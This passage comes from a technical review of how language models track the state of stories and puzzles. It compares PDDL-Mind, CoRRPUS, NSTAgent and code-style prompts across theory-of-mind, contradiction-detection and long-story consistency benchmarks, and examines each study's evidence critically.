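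Yi and colleagues also compared PDDL-Mind with Discrete World Models, which splits the story into pieces and has the language model itself describe the situation after each one. This is close to writing the story state in English without a program. Its results varied greatly by model and test. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MuMa-ToM, Discrete World Models scored 86.1%, 2.5 points below PDDL-Mind. On MMToM-QA, it scored below ordinary chain of thought with all three models.

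### How much the program contributes

Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail these tests mainly because they lose track of the state, not because they reason badly about beliefs. The best check on this is the version without verified states, where the model no longer receives the program's intermediate states, though it presumably still gets its own list of actions. In this version, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.9 points on MMToM-QA, 9.2 on MuMa-ToM and 3.8 on FanToM.

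Those losses are real, but on every benchmark they are less than half of the gain over the chain of thought. On MuMa-ToM, the full system gained 47.0 points, and 37.8 of them remained without the verified states. Much of the benefit seems to come from the model restating the story as a list of simple events before it answers. Restating the story this way could help even when no program runs, as with the CoRRPUS prompts.

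The remaining errors also complicate the conclusion. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of them and traced 13 to bad translations and 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct state. In one story, Karen opens and closes the fridge, then opens the microwave, which contains a bag of chips, and closes that too. The question is whether she is more likely to be looking for chips or a remote control. GPT-4o had an accurate list of what she had seen but still chose the chips, although she had just seen them and left them there.

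Answering questions about belief also takes more than a correct account of the world. Liao and colleagues tested two versions of their system on 50 stories in which an object moves, varying whether the character asked about could see the move. Both versions answered every question about the object's real location correctly. When the character had not seen the move, the version with a separate record for each character answered 99% of the belief questions correctly, compared with 22% for the version without such records. PDDL-Mind's record of what each person has seen does a similar job, but only because someone included it in the domain file.

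### The cost of writing the rules

These systems show that a language model can translate almost perfectly when there are few possible actions and somebody has listed them. They are not evidence of how well the method works when nobody has written the rules, because in each case a person had already decided which facts matter and how every action changes them.

That takes little work for these tests. The bAbI simulator is short, and Yi and colleagues needed only seven actions for all three of their benchmarks. They found that 17 of the 24 verbs in MMToM-QA amount to three actions, and that their system could safely ignore the other seven verbs. "Steps near the sink", for example, matches nothing in the domain file, and no question depends on it. But someone has to know the questions to decide which verbs the system can ignore. Yi and colleagues designed their domain file using examples from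 the benchmarks, and left those examples out of the test.

Rules for even a small, familiar subject are easy to get wrong. For the CLUTRR stories, Nye and colleagues published 29 formulas about family relationships. Under one of them, every grandparent of a person's child is that person's own parent. In an ordinary family, this turns a woman's mother-in-law into her mother, and another formula then makes her husband her brother. The program also ignores any relationship outside its vocabulary, so "Mark is Mary's friend" has no effect on the state. Nye and colleagues say their approach suits tasks with a few critical constraints and becomes less useful when there are many constraints or when people can't easily spell them out.

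### Can the model write the rules?

A language model could write F as well as T. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of programs and models that predict how a text-based world changes, distinguishes systems in which the model predicts the next state from those in which it writes code to predict it. *TESS* (2026), a planning system for agents in a physical environment, takes the second approach. A language model writes one Python function for each type of action, much like the functions that Dong and colleagues wrote by hand.

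The second reduced version of PDDL-Mind tests this idea on stories. GPT-4o wrote a domain file for each benchmark from a single example, and the system used that file for the whole benchmark. Accuracy fell by 13.4 points on MMToM-QA, 9.9 on MuMa-ToM and 8.8 on FanToM, but stayed well above chain of thought, so the reply is partly right. However, this version scored slightly lower on all three benchmarks than the version that had hand-written rules but no program to verify the states.

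The test was also fairly easy. Yi and colleagues had expected a larger drop, and they suggest that one example was enough because the stories within a benchmark are so similar. A model that has to write rules for a single unfamiliar story has no similar example to work from.

Research on planning better shows how models handle larger sets of rules. *Text2World* (2025) tested models on hundreds of PDDL domains and found that even the best, those trained to reason at length, had limited success. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, tested newer models on ten standard domains. When the model wrote the rules in a single pass, a planning program could solve 53% of the problems with DeepSeek-v4-flash and 71% with GPT-5-mini. Asking for a chain of thought first raised these figures to 86% and 84%, and several rounds of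 automatic checking and correction raised them to 95% and 93%.

Most of the remaining failures were in the largest domain, Barman, which has 109 preconditions and effects. The simpler methods solved no Barman problems, and the full procedure solved 47% and 33%. With GPT-5-mini, the rules for Barman contained more than 90% of the correct preconditions and effects, yet two-thirds of the problems remained unsolved, because a few missing conditions can make a set of rules useless. Liu and colleagues also helped the model by supplying the name of every action, what it applies to, and a description of how it changes the state.

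By their definition, a problem counts as solved when the planner finds a plan under the rules the model wrote, so rules that allow too much could pass. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) ran each plan in a separate simulation with the correct rules. It lets a model write PDDL files, test them with planning tools and revise them repeatedly, up to a limit. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, it solved 95 of 106 problems (89.6%), compared with 45.3% for the best earlier method of generating PDDL in the comparison. The same procedure solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31b, 11 with Qwen 3.6 35b and none with Llama 4 Scout, so it works only with models already good at writing PDDL.

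One of the tools has a second copy of the model check the plan for steps that make no sense. This copy sees the plain description of the task but not the PDDL. Without this check, 28 of the 101 plans the system produced failed in the real simulation. The planner had not detected the problems because the plans were valid under the rules the model had written.

The clearest case is a puzzle that Laule and colleagues invented, in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The description omits the constraint that a ring can't move while another ring sits on top of it. Without the reviewer, the model often left this constraint out of its rules and solved 40% of the problems. With the reviewer, it solved 93.3%. The same model solved 96.7% when it planned the moves in words, with no rules and no planner. It evidently could account for stacked rings in particular cases, but often failed to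 write the constraint down as a general rule.

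## Tests on stories in ordinary prose

In the bAbI stories, a few verbs cover every event, and whoever writes the prompt knows beforehand that the question will be about where an object is. Neither is true of ordinary prose. Authors word the same fact in many ways, most sentences have no bearing on a given question, and a small detail can matter many pages later. To test CoRRPUS on more natural sentences, Dong and colleagues used a task from *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that uses GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 words or more. (This is a different Yang from the one who connected GPT-3 to a logic solver.) The task is to decide whether a story contradicts its premise, a short description of the setting and characters.

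To build the test, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3 write a premise and then rewrite one character's description until they saw that it contradicted the original. GPT-3 then wrote a story from each premise, trying again until the story mentioned the contradicted fact. Each story should agree with its own premise and contradict the other, so each round gives two consistent story-premise pairs and two contradictory ones. Fifty rounds produced 200 pairs.

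These stories are closer to ordinary prose than bAbI's, but no person wrote them. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) reports that plot holes are more than twice as common in model-written stories as in the human-written originals. Some of the pairs labelled consistent may therefore contain an unintended contradiction, and a method that finds it is marked wrong.

### CoRRPUS as a contradiction detector

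For this test, Dong and colleagues replaced the location and inventory in the character class with five general attributes of a person: appearance, occupation, gender, age and relations to other characters. The first four start as empty lists, so each can hold several values.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Codex gets one worked example and completes story() for the new story. It does this three times, with some randomness so that the results differ.
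2. A majority vote decides which value each attribute gets.
3. GPT-3 turns the finished state into English sentences.
4. An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, compares the result with the premise. If Joan has blue eyes in the premise and brown eyes in the story, it should flag her appearance.

The entailment model gives each pair a probability of contradiction, and turning that into a yes or a no requires a threshold. A low threshold catches more real contradictions but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of contradictions caught against the share of consistent pairs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. ROC-AUC is the area under this curve, and it has a simple interpretation:

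AUC = P(a contradictory pair scores higher than a consistent pair) + ½ P(they tie)

Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. With 100 pairs of each kind, there are 10,000 ways to match a contradictory pair with a consistent one, and a score of 0.794 means the method ranked about 7,940 of them correctly. This is not the percentage of stories it judged correctly, so these scores aren't comparable with the bAbI accuracies.

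| Method | Model that reads the story | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Question in words, no example | GPT-3 | 0.52 |
| Compare every sentence with every sentence | Entailment model | 0.528 |
| Compare each sentence with the most relevant one | Entailment model | 0.610 |
| Structured-Detect | GPT-3, two instruction-trained versions | 0.684 |
| Code, reusable functions | Codex | 0.704 |
| Code, comments only | Codex | 0.751 |
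| Code, one function per sentence | Codex | 0.794 |

GPT-3 on its own scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. But it had no worked example, only one attempt and no help from the entailment model, so this is probably a low estimate of what it could do when prompted in natural language.

Dong and colleagues write that all three code styles greatly outperform the other methods, but the reusable functions lead Structured-Detect by only 0.02. With 100 pairs of each kind, the standard formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07 for a score in this range. That margin is too small, because the formula treats the pairs as independent although every story appears in two of them. The best code style probably beats Structured-Detect, but the order of the three code styles is much less certain.

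### Why the reusable functions stopped helping

The reusable functions scored highest on bAbI, by more than 20 points, but lowest here. On both tests, writing one function per sentence scored higher than writing comments.

The worked examples suggest why. The go function in the bAbI prompt contained the rule about carried objects, but the functions in this prompt only store a value:

```python
def set_appearance(self, character, appearance):
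    character.appearance.append(appearance)

# In the other two styles, Codex writes:
self.jason.appearance.append("dark blue eyes")

# With reusable functions, it writes:
self.set_appearance(self.jason, "dark blue eyes")
```

Calling the function is no easier than writing the line it contains. Dong and colleagues suspect that such functions make the code harder for Codex to follow.

The test also involves very little state tracking. The code adds each fact to a list and never replaces anything, because it can detect a contradiction only if it keeps both values. All the difficulty is in T, the translation from English, and a better F would not help. Yang and colleagues' own detector, however, sometimes raised a false alarm when a character's attributes had legitimately changed during the story.

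It's harder to explain why one function per sentence did best. Dong and colleagues suggest that it separates the facts from different sentences more clearly than comments do, but they say they are uncertain. Another possibility is that the function style shows Codex what to do with irrelevant sentences. Seven of the twelve functions in the worked example do nothing, whereas the comment style leaves a gap after such sentences.

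The printed example for this style would also crash if run, because the function's name contains "joan_s_husband" in the definition but "joans_husband" in the call. The best score on this test probably came from code that nobody ran, since Codex writes out every value in full and GPT-3 can read the values straight from the code.

### The comparison with Structured-Detect

Structured-Detect seems the fairest comparison, since it also extracts attributes, samples several outputs and uses an entailment model. The largest instruction-trained GPT-3 first writes a numbered list of facts about a character. A much smaller GPT-3 then turns each fact into an attribute and a value, such as "occupation: teacher". Dong and colleagues took its score from the earlier paper and did not rerun it with Codex.

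Moving from Structured-Detect to CoRRPUS therefore changes both the model and the format. It also changes who chooses the attributes, since GPT-3 names them itself in Structured-Detect, while CoRRPUS supplies a fixed list of five. That could matter a lot. If GPT-3 puts Joan's eyes under "eye colour" for the premise and under "appearance" for the story, the two values share no heading and the contradiction goes unnoticed. A fixed list puts both under "appearance".

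Dong and colleagues give some of the credit to this list. They quote a sentence about Mark Woodbury, "a middle-aged man with graying hair and a mustache". Codex recorded his age and two features of his appearance. GPT-3 wrote that he is a middle-aged man with graying hair and a mustache, which includes the same three facts. Codex only sorted them, and a model could do the same by filling in an English form with five headings. Dong and colleagues didn't test such a form, so the 0.11 gap between Structured-Detect and the best code style is weak evidence that Python itself helps.

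A better score on this test also doesn't guarantee better stories. Yang and colleagues used Structured-Detect in a module that found contradictions in GPT-3's stories and had GPT-3 correct them. Readers judged 57.3% of the stories coherent with the module and 60.3% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The module could fix isolated details, but it sometimes made unwanted changes.

### A game in which facts change

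Dong's text adventure system, COTTAGE, is a better test of tracking in prose because the player keeps changing the world. Its prompt gives the model more choice over which facts to track than the Re3 prompt does. Every place, character and item has a free-text description and a set of properties, and GPT-3.5 can invent new properties. In one game, it added "Has wand" to the player and "Destroyed" to a cloak.

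The version with state updates gave consistent replies to provocative commands 86% of the time, compared with 53% for the version without them. As the simplest alternative, Dong asked ChatGPT to play the part of the game with no stored state, and its replies were consistent 40% of the time. In a more flexible version of COTTAGE, GPT wrote new action functions whenever the player tried something unexpected. That version scored 60%, which suggests that most of the gain depended on actions a person had programmed beforehand.

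One of Dong's transcripts shows how the free-text part can go wrong. When the player first enters a hall, GPT-3 describes a wand lying on a table, and GPT-3.5 copies that description into the stored state. The player takes the wand, leaves and comes back. The game's list of objects in the hall no longer includes the wand, but the stored description still has it on the table. GPT-3 repeats the mistake, and the consistency check passes it. Taking the wand should have changed the hall's description, but no rule linked the two.

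The generated actions have a similar weakness. When a player throws away a stone, GPT-3.5 writes an action that calls a destroy_item function, while GPT-3 describes the stone landing in the forest nearby. A player who then looked for the stone in the forest would presumably not find it, though Dong presents the example as a success and the next command correctly shows an empty inventory.

### Novel-length stories without code

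Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, keep an explicit state for much longer stories and use no program to represent it. Their system, NSTAgent, writes a novel one chapter at a time from a fixed outline. The state is in JSON, a plain-text format for named values, and has three parts:

| Part of the state | What it holds | What happens after each chapter |
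|---|---|---|
| Characters | Location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition | A complete new description replaces the old one |
| Past events | Completed events that may affect the plot and aren't in the outline | The model adds new events |
| Future requirements | Planted clues, open questions and promises | The model adds new ones and removes those it has resolved |

A small program applies these changes but does not work out their consequences. For example, it has no rule about carried objects, so if a character leaves town with a letter, the model has to write down both the new location and that she still has the letter. This makes NSTAgent closer to CoRRPUS's comment style than to its reusable functions.

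The model receives the outline and the current state before each chapter. It receives earlier chapters only if it searches them or retrieves one in full. Wan and Chen's main comparison is with RollSum, which uses the same outline but keeps its notes as a prose summary that it rewrites after every chapter.

A third model judged the results by checking roughly the last 10,000 words of each story for contradictions with everything that came before. The table gives the average number of contradictions the judge reported per 10,000 words, from 100 stories at each length (50 at the longest).

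| Writing model | Story length in words | Prose summary | Typed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10,000 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20,000 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50,000 | 9.10 | 7.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100,000 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

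With GPT-5.6 Luna, the typed state made no difference at 10,000 words but helped more as stories got longer. Wan and Chen's explanation is that a strong model can fit nearly everything important about a short story into a summary, so a more careful record adds little.

The summaries go wrong because the model keeps paraphrasing them. In one novel, Dr. Vale gives her year of birth as 1961. A later summary describes her as "born approximately 1963", and near the end she gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. In NSTAgent's version, she was born in 1969, and every later description of her repeats that year.

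The typed state also preserves errors. In one horror story, Bishop Armitage becomes Bishop Haldane in a later chapter. The model records the new name, and Armitage never appears again. The judge reported 15 contradictions in that story and 6 in the version written from a summary. NSTAgent has a tool for correcting earlier text, but the models used it at most about twice per story on average.

The absolute numbers deserve some caution because, in a separate check, the judge flagged a contradiction of the expected kind in a quarter of the passages that contained none, and it often counted one real contradiction several times. The judge also comes from the same model family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, these faults affect both methods, and the results with GPT-5.6 Luna are in the same direction at the longer lengths.

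### Code, or any explicit record?

NSTAgent's results show that an explicit record can help without any code, but the comparison with RollSum does not separate the effect of the record from that of the search tools. Wan and Chen tested the two separately with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words. The full system made 2.57 fewer errors per 10,000 words than RollSum. The advantage was 1.13 with only the record and 1.52 with only the search tools, so letting the model reread its own story helped at least as much as having it keep a typed record.

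Structure alone isn't enough to prevent contradictions either. On 10,000-word stories, Wan and Chen also tested DOME, an earlier system that stores the story as a knowledge graph (a network of entities and the relations between them). The graph is more formal than NSTAgent's state, which consists largely of short paragraphs under fixed headings. DOME made about 3,500 calls to the model per story and had the most contradictions of the five methods, 16.8 per 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 9.3 for writing the whole story in one go. Wan and Chen ran DOME on only 20 prompts, but the gap is large.

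The notation used to record state can also matter. In *StateAct* (2024), GPT-3.5 recorded its current state while carrying out simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 77.0% of them when it wrote the state in plain text and 58.5% when it used JSON. But *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) reports that JSON made a model more accurate at predicting how a text game would change. None of these experiments gives one model the same facts about the same stories in Python, JSON and English, so the evidence supports keeping a record of the state but doesn't favour code over other ways of writing it.

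### Someone has to choose the facts

All these systems need a decision about what to record, and in CoRRPUS the user makes it. That decision can leave out an important fact, as in Dong and colleagues' worked example for the Re3 test. In the premise, Joan Westfall has died in a car accident, and the rest of the story is about her family's grief. The code records her gender, her husband and her son, but not whether she is alive, so if she appeared alive later in the story, nothing in the state would contradict it.

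In the same example, Jason is Joan's son, but one sentence mentions his sister-in-law's belongings, and the code records Joan as both his mother and his sister-in-law. A check that compares values under the same heading would not catch this error, because "mother" and "sister-in-law" are separate headings.

The obvious remedy is to add more fields. *ConWriter* (2026) has fields for world rules, events, relations, time and unresolved constraints, among others. *Narrative World Model* (2026) adds what each character knows, the order in which the story reveals its facts, and whether promises to the reader have been fulfilled. Each added field covers only a kind of mistake that the designers anticipated.

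Other systems give the model more freedom in how it records the story. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model names the entries itself. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) uses a numbered list of facts in plain English, such as whether the player knows who the villain is. This avoids the kind of gap that left Joan's death unrecorded, but the same fact can again appear under two names, as it did in Structured-Detect.

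The model also has to judge what is worth recording. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a system for interactive stories, prompts its model to make updates only when a change is meaningful and lasting. Wan and Chen ask for events that may affect the later plot, which their model can judge fairly well because it has the outline of the whole novel. A model reading someone else's story for the first time has no outline, so it must either record a great deal that will never matter or know in advance what the questions will be about, as Codex in effect did.

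## Code used only as a way of writing the problem

Code might help a model even if nobody runs it. Codex did better on bAbI with the simplest CoRRPUS prompt than with English, though the CoRRPUS prompt also contained extra hints. Several other teams have compared code and English as ways of writing the same problem, in experiments where the model reads or writes code but no interpreter runs it.

### Procedures and causes written as Python

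The idea appeared two months before CoRRPUS in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (Madaan, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which used the same version of Codex. They reasoned that a model trained on code has been trained on a lot of structured text, so it should write a structure such as a network of steps more easily in Python than in a notation that is rare in its training data.

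One of their three tests, ProPara, is state tracking in descriptions of processes. A text on photosynthesis explains that roots absorb water from the soil and that the water then flows to the leaf. The model has to give the location of the water, the light and the carbon dioxide after each step. Shortened to the water alone, the code looks like this:

```python
def main():
    # state_0 tracks the location of the water
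    def init():
        state_0 = "soil"
    def roots_absorb_water_from_soil():
        state_0 = "roots"
    def water_flows_to_leaf():
        state_0 = "leaf"
```

This is very close to CoRRPUS's Specific Functions style. The code only lays out the answer. Running it would achieve nothing, because Python discards a variable set inside a function when the function ends.

Madaan and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's stated facts that were correct with the share of the true facts it found. Codex with the code prompt scored 63.0, and GPT-3 with a text prompt scored 58.0. Each prompt had three worked examples, and each score is an average over five different sets of examples. Since both the model and the prompt changed, the five-point difference could come from either.

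For their other two tasks, they also swapped the prompts, which is the test missing from the CoRRPUS experiments. One task was to work out which steps of an everyday activity have to come before which others. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Text prompt | Code prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| Codex | 44.5 | 56.5 |

With the text prompt, Codex was 1.4 points ahead of GPT-3, almost the same as its lead on bAbI. The code prompt helped both models, Codex about twice as much as GPT-3. If the same pattern holds for stories, training on code helps mainly when the prompt is also code. The GPT-3 figures are uncertain, however, because the paper's main comparison reports a score of 48.9 for GPT-3 on this task with a text prompt, which would leave the code prompt almost no advantage for that model.

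Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *The Magic of IF*, tested whether conditional statements help a model reason about causes. (This is a different Liu from the two in earlier sections.) In one of their tasks, Jenny goes to work with the window slightly open and comes home to a mess, and the model has to supply the missing event, such as a bird flying in. The prompt lays out the story like this:

```python
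def main():
    premise()
    if hypothesis():
        ending()
```

Each function contains one sentence of the story as a comment, and the model writes the comment for the missing event. In the second task, the model rewrites the end of a story after one event has changed, and the prompt puts the two versions under `if` and `elif`.

Liu and colleagues also swapped the prompts. The table gives their ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of an output's wording appears in a reference answer in the same order.

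| Task | Model | Text prompt | Code prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing event | GPT-3 | 27.0 | 31.1 |
| Missing event | Codex | 37.5 | 39.6 |
| New ending | GPT-3 | 54.7 | 48.5 |
| New ending | Codex | 61.3 | 70.0 |

Code lowered GPT-3's score on the second task, perhaps because the longer program was harder to follow. On the first task, replacing the function names with functionA, functionB and so on made almost no difference, and Java and C did slightly better than Python. Swapping two of these anonymous functions, so that the code put the events in the wrong logical order, lowered Codex's score from 39.1 to 30.3. So the order of the events mattered much more than the programming language.

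It is hard to say how much of this is reasoning. Wording shared with the reference is a poor measure of whether an explanation makes sense. On a sample of 100 stories, GPT-4 scored 29.2 and Codex 39.8, partly because GPT-4's answers were more detailed than the references. The "text" model is also a doubtful stand-in for a model without code training. Madaan and Liu both used text-davinci-002, which Liu and colleagues describe as a descendant of Codex that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. If that is right, both tables compare Codex with a further-trained version of itself.

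### Documents rewritten as variables and if-blocks

Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, kept the model the same and changed only the prompt, or tried to. The model first translates a document and a question into code, with a few examples to guide it. The same model then receives the code, reasons in ordinary words and answers. The original sentences stay in the code as comments. A rule about who may handle a dead person's estate becomes something like this:

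```python
# You can apply if you are 18 or over and the closest heir.
if applicant_age >= 18 and closest_heir:
    can_apply = True
```

Puerto and colleagues used three sources of questions. ConditionalQA has questions about government policies, such as who qualifies for a payment. ShARC has shorter questions about official rules, and the answer can be yes, no or "not enough information". BoardgameQA uses made-up board games with animals as players, in which rules can conflict and the answer takes one, two or three steps of reasoning. The sentences in BoardgameQA are already close to logic, and so is the code. The rule that an amberjack short of food removes one of the carp's pieces becomes `rule1() = difficulty_finding_food(amberjack) => remove_piece(amberjack, carp)`, which is not valid Python.

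The models tested were GPT-3.5 and two smaller models from Mistral AI, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B. The prompts included one worked example for each possible answer, and all the scores are versions of F1.

| Questions | GPT-3.5, text | GPT-3.5, code | Mixtral, text | Mixtral, code | Mistral, text | Mistral, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA | 58.70 | 60.60 | 48.17 | 44.73 | 35.74 | 33.28 |
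| ShARC | 62.95 | 54.98 | 53.77 | 59.06 | 43.60 | 49.92 |
| BoardgameQA, 1 step | 51.15 | 58.67 | 56.38 | 53.33 | 47.40 | 53.80 |
| BoardgameQA, 2 steps | 37.42 | 55.56 | 39.64 | 47.39 | 48.78 | 51.27 |
| BoardgameQA, 3 steps | 27.77 | 50.29 | 30.15 | 44.72 | 47.86 | 48.79 |

The code prompt did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Its largest gain was 22.5 points, for GPT-3.5 on the three-step board games, and its largest loss was 8.0 points, for the same model on ShARC. The text prompt also did better twice on ConditionalQA, which has long passages of ordinary prose and fewer rules to chain together.

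Translation quality may explain part of this pattern. Puerto and colleagues checked ten translations from each source by hand. All the board-game translations were perfect, but on ConditionalQA GPT-3.5 got eight right, Mixtral six and Mistral four. In a typical error, the model dropped the `if` line and kept the line below it. In the estate example, that would set `can_apply = True` for everybody.

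#### How solid is the 22.5-point gain?

The board-game questions have three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 if each were equally common. GPT-3.5 scored 27.77 with the text prompt, so something besides the difficulty of the reasoning was probably lowering its score. Puerto and colleagues found that it answered "not enough information" far too often. Their code prompt marks the variable that holds the answer, which may push the model to commit to one of the other two answers. In the one-step example they print, the instructions before the code also tell the model to apply a rule if and only if it knows the rule's condition holds. The text prompt doesn't include this instruction, though a person wrote it and could have put it there just as easily.

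The text score also depended heavily on the worked examples. On the questions used for development, GPT-3.5 averaged 31.5 with the text prompt over two sets of examples, with a standard deviation of 13.4, so it scored roughly 20 with one set and above 40 with the other. Puerto and colleagues used the better set for the final test, yet the score there was 27.77. If GPT-3.5's usual score with good examples is nearer 40, the code prompt's advantage is about 10 points.

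More examples also narrowed the gap. GPT-3.5 still did better with one code example per answer than with three text examples, but on the one-step games Mixtral scored 65.5 with two text examples per answer, higher than with any number of code examples.

Results from two more models bear on whether a model needs code training to benefit from code prompts. Llama 2 7B, which is meant mainly for ordinary text, did worse with code than with text on all four sets of questions. Code Llama, which Meta built by training Llama 2 further on code, scored 0.4 to 5.6 points higher with code on the board games. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of code training, but the two models also differ in how Meta trained them to follow instructions. On ShARC, Code Llama scored 58.3 with text and 18.6 with code, because it often printed an empty line where the answer should have been.

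### Taking the code prompt apart

To find out which part of the code prompt helps, Puerto and colleagues changed one part at a time and ran GPT-3.5 on the development questions again. The changes were these:

- They replaced the code with short, simple sentences, each stating a single fact.
- They translated the code back into English, keeping its concise statement of each condition.
- They gave variables and functions meaningless names such as var_1.
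- They swapped in code from a different question.
- They deleted the comments that contain the original text.

The table shows how many points the score fell with each change, compared with the full code prompt. The last row gives the drop for the plain text prompt, calculated from the averages in the main experiment.

| Change | ConditionalQA | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 2.7 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 19.3 |
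| Code translated back into English | 4.7 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Meaningless names | 1.6 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Code from another question | 3.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| No original text | 14.0 (yes/no questions only) | 16.7 | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| Plain text prompt | 1.1 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 16.1 |

The second row supports a different reading from that of Puerto and colleagues, who conclude from the drop in score after every change that code syntax itself improves the model's reasoning. On the board games, the plain text prompt lowered the score by 15 to 22 points, while the English translation of the code lowered it by only 1 to 5. So most of the gain remained when the prompt contained no code.

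One of the board-game rules shows how this could happen. The original opens with a warning to be careful and ends with an aside that the result may or may not be a problem. The code leaves out both, as does its English translation, a plain "if … then" sentence. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a clean copy of each rule next to the original. The translated prompt, a kind of English counterpart that Dong and colleagues never tried, performed almost as well as the code.

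The simple sentences did much worse on the three-step games, though they look like a similar test. For the board games, Puerto and colleagues simplified the facts but not the rules, which were the hardest part of the text, because simplifying the rules lowered the scores further. The facts were already short and were the easiest part, and splitting them up made it harder to tell which animal they were about.

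In the fourth row, GPT-3.5 was given code from another question and still scored about 6 to 13 points higher on the board games than with the plain text prompt. Irrelevant code can't supply any logic for the problem, so the remaining advantage presumably comes from something else that the code prompts share, such as their different instructions, or from the unreliable text scores. Each altered prompt had only one run, so differences of a few points may well be noise.

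On most questions, deleting the original text lowered the model's score the most, and on the one-step games it left the model slightly below its plain-text score. The code thus worked as an addition to the text but was a poor substitute for it. The pattern was less regular in the smaller models. On the three-step games, deleting the comments lowered Mistral's score by 29 points but raised Mixtral's by 5.

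### A test of what the model remembers

Puerto and colleagues suspected that code helps a model keep track of the values of variables, since a variable's definition in a program can be hundreds of lines away from its use. To test this, they stopped GPT-3.5 after each line of its reasoning and asked it about facts from the question's background. In a question about child custody, for example, they asked whether the children had lived with the speaker for the last four years. GPT-3.5 could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and a wrong answer counted as a memory error. The table gives the percentage of memory errors separately for questions that GPT-3.5 went on to answer correctly and incorrectly.

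| Questions | Correct answer, text | Correct answer, code | Incorrect answer, text | Incorrect answer, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA | 71.1% | 4.4% | 60.8% | 11.4% |
| BoardgameQA, 1 step | 39.3% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 22.1% |
| BoardgameQA, 2 steps | 44.8% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| BoardgameQA, 3 steps | 54.0% | 14.2% | 52.1% | 17.0% |

The differences are very large, but they don't show better state tracking of the kind stories need. The facts in the test come from the prompt and stay true throughout, so the model only has to repeat them, not update them. With the code prompt this is close to copying, because the prompt contains a line that sets the variable to True. Puerto and colleagues also worded the ConditionalQA test differently for the two prompts, asking for the value of a named variable with code and whether a sentence was true from the speaker's point of view with text.

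They checked whether the test measures something the model relies on. If it does, errors on it should be more common when the final answer is wrong. This holds for all four sets of questions with code, but with text it fails on ConditionalQA, as they note, and on the three-step games, where they don't mention the failure. On ConditionalQA, GPT-3.5 seemingly got 71% of the facts wrong when its final answer was correct. A more natural explanation is that the interruption confused it, or that it answered "unknown" to be safe.

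Mixtral's results weaken the link further. On the two-step and three-step games, it made more memory errors with code than with text, up to 94% against 63%, although it answered the questions in those games better with code. Mistral couldn't do the test at all. Puerto and colleagues say their set-up probably works only with very capable models. A more informative test would use a story in which the facts change and ask the same question in the same words under both prompts.

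### The same exchange as a story and as code

La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, ran a comparison in which the facts do change. People trade goods, and the model has to say how many of something one person has at the end. Each problem exists as a story and as a program with one variable for each quantity. A short case might look like this:

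```python
ann = 3       # Ann has three apples.
bob = 5       # Bob has five apples.
ann += bob    # Bob gives all his apples to Ann.
bob = 0
```

Each problem had 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 exchanges or lines of code. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, each received 30 problems of every length in three separate runs. They could reason step by step in writing but had no code interpreter.

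Neither form was better for every model. GPT-4 did better on the stories and GPT-4o on the code, with a gap on the longer problems. GPT-3.5 also did better on the code. For each model, accuracy on the two forms moved together as the problems got longer. La Malfa and colleagues were interested in this because they wanted to know whether automatically generated programs could replace hand-written story problems in tests.

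The mistakes on the stories resemble those in the football example. GPT-4o often subtracted goods from one person without adding them to the other, or forgot that somebody who had given everything away now had nothing. The code has a separate line for each of these changes, so the model doesn't have to infer one half of the exchange from the other, as it does in the story. This makes it more surprising that GPT-4 did better on the stories.

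In a harder version, only a few of the exchanges affected the answer. Llama always did better on the code. GPT-4o did well on short programs, but its accuracy dropped to zero as they got longer. La Malfa and colleagues also converted the numbered-boxes test into code. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did very well on both forms, and Llama did much better on the code. But the English version may be too well known to be a fair test, because a GPT-3.5 model given the beginning of some of its items completed them almost word for word, including the answer.

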